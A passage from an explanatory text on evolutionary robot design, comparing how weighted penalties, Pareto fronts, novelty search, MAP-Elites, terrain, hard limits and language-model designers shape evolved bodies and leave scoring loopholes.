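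To set an energy penalty, the designer has to know how much distance a unit of energy is worth. With a Pareto front, the designer only needs to know which quantities matter, but someone still has to choose a robot at the end, and part of the population evolves toward extremes that nobody wants.

### Ventrella's extra terms for the head

In the 1990s Jeffrey Ventrella tried adding several terms to the fitness function at once. His *Emergent Morphology* describes simulated creatures whose bodies and movements evolved together. The head was the point where the first body segment began. The fitness function had no term for it, so evolution used it like any other part. Some creatures swung their heads wildly to shift their weight, and one used its head as a third foot.

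Ventrella wanted more realistic behaviour, so he added three terms to the one for locomotion:

- a reward for the head's average height
- a penalty for the length of the path the head traced
- a penalty for the accumulated impact of the head on the ground.

Ventrella kept the weight on locomotion constant and varied the other weights. The reward for height produced upright creatures, some vaguely human, with a large tail like a kangaroo's. They had no sense of balance and could hardly have walked on two legs for long, so the tail served as a third support. Another creature evolved under the same reward looked like a six-legged horse and walked sideways. When he penalised head movement and collisions, other parts of the body evolved to both hold the head steady and move the creature. One creature from a population with slight constraints on head movement travelled backwards, which none of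 the fitness terms discouraged.

When the penalty for head movement was too heavy, the whole population stopped moving. Ventrella had to adjust the penalties several times. He notes that the right weights depend on how many ways the body can move, how long the trial lasts and how the physics works. Weights that suit one experiment may therefore fail in another.

A penalty on head movement can leave a population motionless even when a good walker would score well under it. Suppose a creature earns one point for each metre it travels and loses 0.4 points for each metre its head moves. A perfectly smooth walker's head moves one metre per metre travelled, so it gains 0.6 points. A clumsy creature whose head moves three metres over the same distance loses 0.2 points, and would score higher by standing still. Early gaits are usually clumsy, so selection may remove every creature that moves before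 a smooth walker can evolve. To avoid this, the designer has to know how badly the first creatures will move as well as how steady the final ones should be.

### What lay on the front at each stiffness

Corucci and colleagues avoided weights by keeping distance and the amounts of muscle (their stand-in for energy) and material as separate objectives. They tested five materials, each ten times stiffer than the last, and ran evolution 15 times for each material on land and in water. They then pooled the runs for each material and plotted the front for distance and muscle.

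| Stiffness of material | Robots sampled from the front on land |
|---|---|
| 0.001 MPa | Collapsed under their own weight |
| 0.01 MPa | Crawled or inched along |
| 0.1 MPa | Bounced and ran |
| 1 MPa | Stood upright and walked |
| 10 MPa | Stood upright and walked |

On land, the designer would have faced little trade-off between distance and muscle. The softest robots could not move, but among the rest, stiffer robots travelled further with less muscle, until distance levelled off at a stiffness of 1 MPa. Corucci and colleagues estimate that a body of that stiffness sags by about 1.5 per cent under gravity. At 0.1 MPa it sags by 15 per cent, too much for legs to hold it clear of the ground.

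In water, the objectives conflicted. The softest robots swam furthest on average and the stiffest used the least muscle, but the best combinations of the two came from the middle stiffness, 0.1 MPa. The averages alone would not have shown this. Most of the swimmers sampled from the fronts had tentacle-like limbs, many of them passive, and a few had flapping wings. Several had evolved a hole through the body that reduced drag.

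Some of the best swimmers made of the stiffest material got their thrust from rapid vibrations caused by parts of the body colliding. Corucci and colleagues report this as another way of swimming, and it may be, since a vibrating surface can push against water. But it also resembles the way Sims's jumpers struck their own corners together, so a rerun with a shorter time step would be a sensible check. Pareto selection does not protect against simulator exploits, because a robot stays on the front if a simulator error lets it travel farther than any robot could without the error.

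### Rewarding variety

Novelty search instead rewards a creature for being unlike the others. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, applied it to the bodies of block creatures in a system that Krcah had built. They described each creature by its height, mass and number of active joints.

The program stored a sample of past creatures in an archive. To score a new creature x, it found the 15 nearest points among the archive and the current population, and calculated

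ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where k is 15 and μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. A creature in a crowded part of the space scores low, and one with unusual proportions scores high.

Novelty alone does not reward movement, so Lehman and Stanley added a second objective, local competition, which is the number of those 15 neighbours that travel less far than the creature. Suppose a tall, thin creature travels 6 metres and outdistances 12 of its neighbours, while a compact four-legged one travels 30 metres but outdistances only 5 of its own. The tall creature scores higher on local competition, although it is much slower.

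The researchers compared four versions, running each one 15 times with populations of 1,000 creatures. All four also favoured genomes with an unusual number of parts.

| What selection rewarded | Greatest distance | Variety of bodies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Joint second | Least |
| Novelty | Least | Joint greatest |
| Novelty, and distance compared with the whole population | Greatest | Third |
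| Novelty, and distance compared with similar bodies | Joint second | Joint greatest |

Runs with local competition often kept worm-like, one-legged and four-legged creatures until the end. One final population contained a very tall hopper, a heavy crab-like creature and two different quadrupeds, one of which used a tail for balance. Selection for distance, with or without novelty, generally ended with a single body plan. The more varied populations had lower top speeds, because keeping several body plans in a population of fixed size leaves fewer creatures for improving the fastest design.

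Quality-diversity methods look for good performance across many kinds of body. MAP-Elites, a simpler one, divides the space of possible bodies into cells and keeps the best robot in each.

Keeping a variety of bodies in the population can expose a loophole, because the creatures that exploit it no longer displace all the others. Suppose a tall tower gains 1.5 metres by falling, while the best tall walker so far covers 1 metre. The tower wins among tall bodies, but short walkers survive because they compete only with each other. A designer who looks through the final population will find both, and may notice that the tall creatures never take a step.

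However, the measure still counts a fall as travel, so any tall walker that covers less ground than the tower loses its place in the map. The map may also fail to separate bodies that exploit the measure from bodies that actually walk. If a small twitching flap gave false speed to bodies of every height and mass, it could spread to every part of the map. The designer therefore needs to know in advance which features of a body are worth varying, and a loophole shows up clearly only if it depends on one of them.

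### A repair term that shapes legs

A fitness term that keeps bodies sensible is itself a proxy, and selection acts on it as on any other score. Chand and Howard (2021), in *Multi-Level Evolution for Robotic Design*, evolved legs first and then robots that used them. Each leg was a chain of flat polygons thickened by a constant amount. The program assigned each part one of 16 materials, which differed in friction and bounciness. MAP-Elites filled an archive with legs, and a second search attached them in pairs to a body and scored the robot by how far it travelled.

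At the first stage, a leg's fitness was the ratio of volume to surface area, averaged over its parts, so no leg had to move anything. Chand and Howard chose this ratio to avoid long flat shapes. Nitschke, Howard and Aslan used the same ratio in *Automating Robot Design with Multi-Level Evolution* (2024). The table applies it to three invented parts, each 1 unit thick.

| Part | Volume | Surface area | Ratio |
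|---|---|---|---|
| Small square, 1 × 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Narrow strip, 4 × 0.25 | 1 | 10.5 | 0.10 |
| Large strip, 8 × 2 | 16 | 52 | 0.31 |

The square scores higher than the narrow strip, as intended. The large strip scores higher still, although it is four times as long as it is wide, because the ratio rises with size as well as compactness. MAP-Elites reduces this problem by comparing a leg only with others of similar length, friction, bounciness and angularity. Even so, a leg made of a few large parts should score higher than one of the same length made of many small parts, whether or not it would walk better.

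The term also applies to single parts, not to the finished leg. In the 2024 study, the best robot on flat ground with good grip had back legs in which four parts clumped together into flat flippers, which it used for traction. The compact parts had combined into something close to the shape that the term was meant to prevent. A stricter term might have removed these useful flippers before any robot was tested with them.

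Neither study evolved legs without the compactness term, so the term's effect on the robots is unknown. To choose such a term well, the designer has to know what a good leg looks like before seeing one walk. Chand and Howard found that robots with short legs performed poorly. A designer could have built this knowledge into the first stage, but they learned it from the second.

### Limits, terrain and inspection

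A hard limit rules out a body or a movement. In both multi-level studies, a trial ended with a score of zero if the robot crossed a side boundary or turned too far from its course. Chand and Howard explain that robots might otherwise have gained distance by moving diagonally or rotating. But a hard limit gives no partial credit. When Chand and Howard put their best robot from a high-grip floor on ice, it slid round sideways and scored zero, the same as a robot that never moved.

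Limits on separate dimensions can also allow bad combinations. *Debate2Create* (2025) reports that an ordinary search produced a two-legged walker with legs thicker than they were long, even though every dimension was within its allowed range. To set limits, a designer has to know the range of acceptable bodies, and the search will miss any good bodies outside those limits.

Harder terrain can discourage a type of body even if no term in the fitness measure mentions it. In *RoboMorph*, Qiu, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) evolved robots on four kinds of terrain.

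| Ground | Best robot |
|---|---|
| Ridges | Four long legs with knees that swung upwards |
| Flat | Low body on four short limbs with free-spinning wheels |
| Ice | Six legs splayed outwards |
| Platforms under low beams | Similar to the flat-ground robot, but lower, with shorter limbs |

Beams of this kind would obstruct one of Sims's towers even without a penalty for height. But the designer has to know where the robot will work, and the terrain's effect on the body can be hard to predict. Auerbach and Bongard tended to get more complex bodies on harder ground. Nitschke and colleagues later used four surfaces: a flat floor and a 15-degree slope, each with good and poor grip. Their best robots on the three harder surfaces, however, were significantly simpler on average than those on the easiest one, measured by the number of legs and the parts in each leg.

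Inspection by a person requires the least advance knowledge, since people often recognise a bad solution that they could not have described. But it takes time, and most researchers will look only at the highest-scoring robots. Watching one four-second trial for each of the ten million robots in a run by Strgar and colleagues would take about 15 months nonstop. Chand and Howard's archives held about 900 robots with 30-second trials, which would take seven and a half hours to watch.

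### Language models as designers and authors of the measure

Since 2024, researchers have also used language models for parts of the design work. In RoboMorph, a language model replaces random mutation. Its prompt includes three of the best designs so far, and it proposes new ones using rules that keep every robot symmetrical and buildable. Qiu and colleagues left the scores out of the prompt because the model kept proposing similar designs when they were included.

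The fitness function was an ordinary one, the average forward speed of the robot's head. It had a possible loophole because a trial ended early if the robot's height left the permitted range, and the program averaged speed only over the steps completed. A robot that lunged at 3 metres per second and collapsed after half a second would score 3, while a steady walker at 1 metre per second would score 1. Training probably discourages this, because a controller that falls loses the reward it could still have earned. Qiu and colleagues report no such robot, but using a language model to propose the bodies does not correct this flaw in the score.

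Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMoRe*, had a model write both the robots' bodies and the reward functions used to train them. The program ranked the robots by distance travelled divided by body volume. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, the winning robot scored about 41 times as high as the human design but covered only 53 per cent of the distance, which implies a body with about one seventy-seventh of the volume. On a four-legged task, a conventional search found a robot that travelled more than twice as far as the model's, but it was so much bulkier that it got one forty-fourth of the score.

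In that task the model could change ten dimensions of the body but not its motors, so a thinner leg would weigh less and still be driven with the same force. Sims had prevented this by tying a joint's strength to its cross-section. These designs are good if the aim is to save material and somebody could build legs that thin with motors that strong, but the formula selected the wrong designs if the aim is a fast robot.

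*Debate2Create* separates the score used for training from the score used for selection, explicitly to reduce specification gaming. One model proposes changes to the body, and another criticises them and writes a reward function for each new body. After training, the system ranks the robots by a fixed score that neither model can alter. Other models' comments on speed, stability, energy and novelty do not count toward the ranking.

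This arrangement caught at least one loophole. Some robots collected the training reward by moving back and forth, so the model that wrote the rewards added a penalty for moving backwards. Such robots gain little on the fixed score, so they don't win just by doing well in training.

The fixed score can also have loopholes. In *Debate2Create* it is the robot's distance from its starting point, added up over every step of the trial. In a trial of 1,000 steps, a robot that immediately falls, lands 5 metres away and stays there scores about 5,000. A robot that walks steadily and finishes 10 metres away gets about the same score, although it ends up twice as far from the start. The experiments adjusted the dimensions of standard robots and reported no falling towers, but in a freer search this score would double the value of a fall relative to steady walking, compared with scoring by final distance.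 *Debate2Create* warns that a fixed measure "reduces this risk but does not remove it". To use the method elsewhere, a designer has to supply a range of possible bodies, a template for the rewards and the fixed score, which the paper describes as the most important of the three.

*LACE-CRAFT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the same division and the same kind of score. Each new body inherits the controller of the current best robot, which continues training and competes with the new designs. On five tasks, the results were 6 to 92 per cent better than those of *Debate2Create*, with somewhat more training. One of the models takes video frames and measurements of the winner and produces a possible explanation of what is going wrong, which automates part of what Krcah did by watching. This explanation can influence the next proposals but cannot reject a robot, so a body that exploits the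 score would still win the round even if the explanation described the exploit correctly.

In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text, compares image sequences of two soft creatures in motion and picks the one that moves more "adorably", for example, or more "weirdly". These choices determine which creatures reproduce. The method suits aims that nobody can write as a formula, and the designer has to supply little more than a word. But the model's choices are only a proxy for a person's, and evolution can favour bodies that win the comparison on a few still images without having the intended quality. Before relying on the model, the designer would need to know that its choices match those of human viewers, including for creatures unfamiliar to both.
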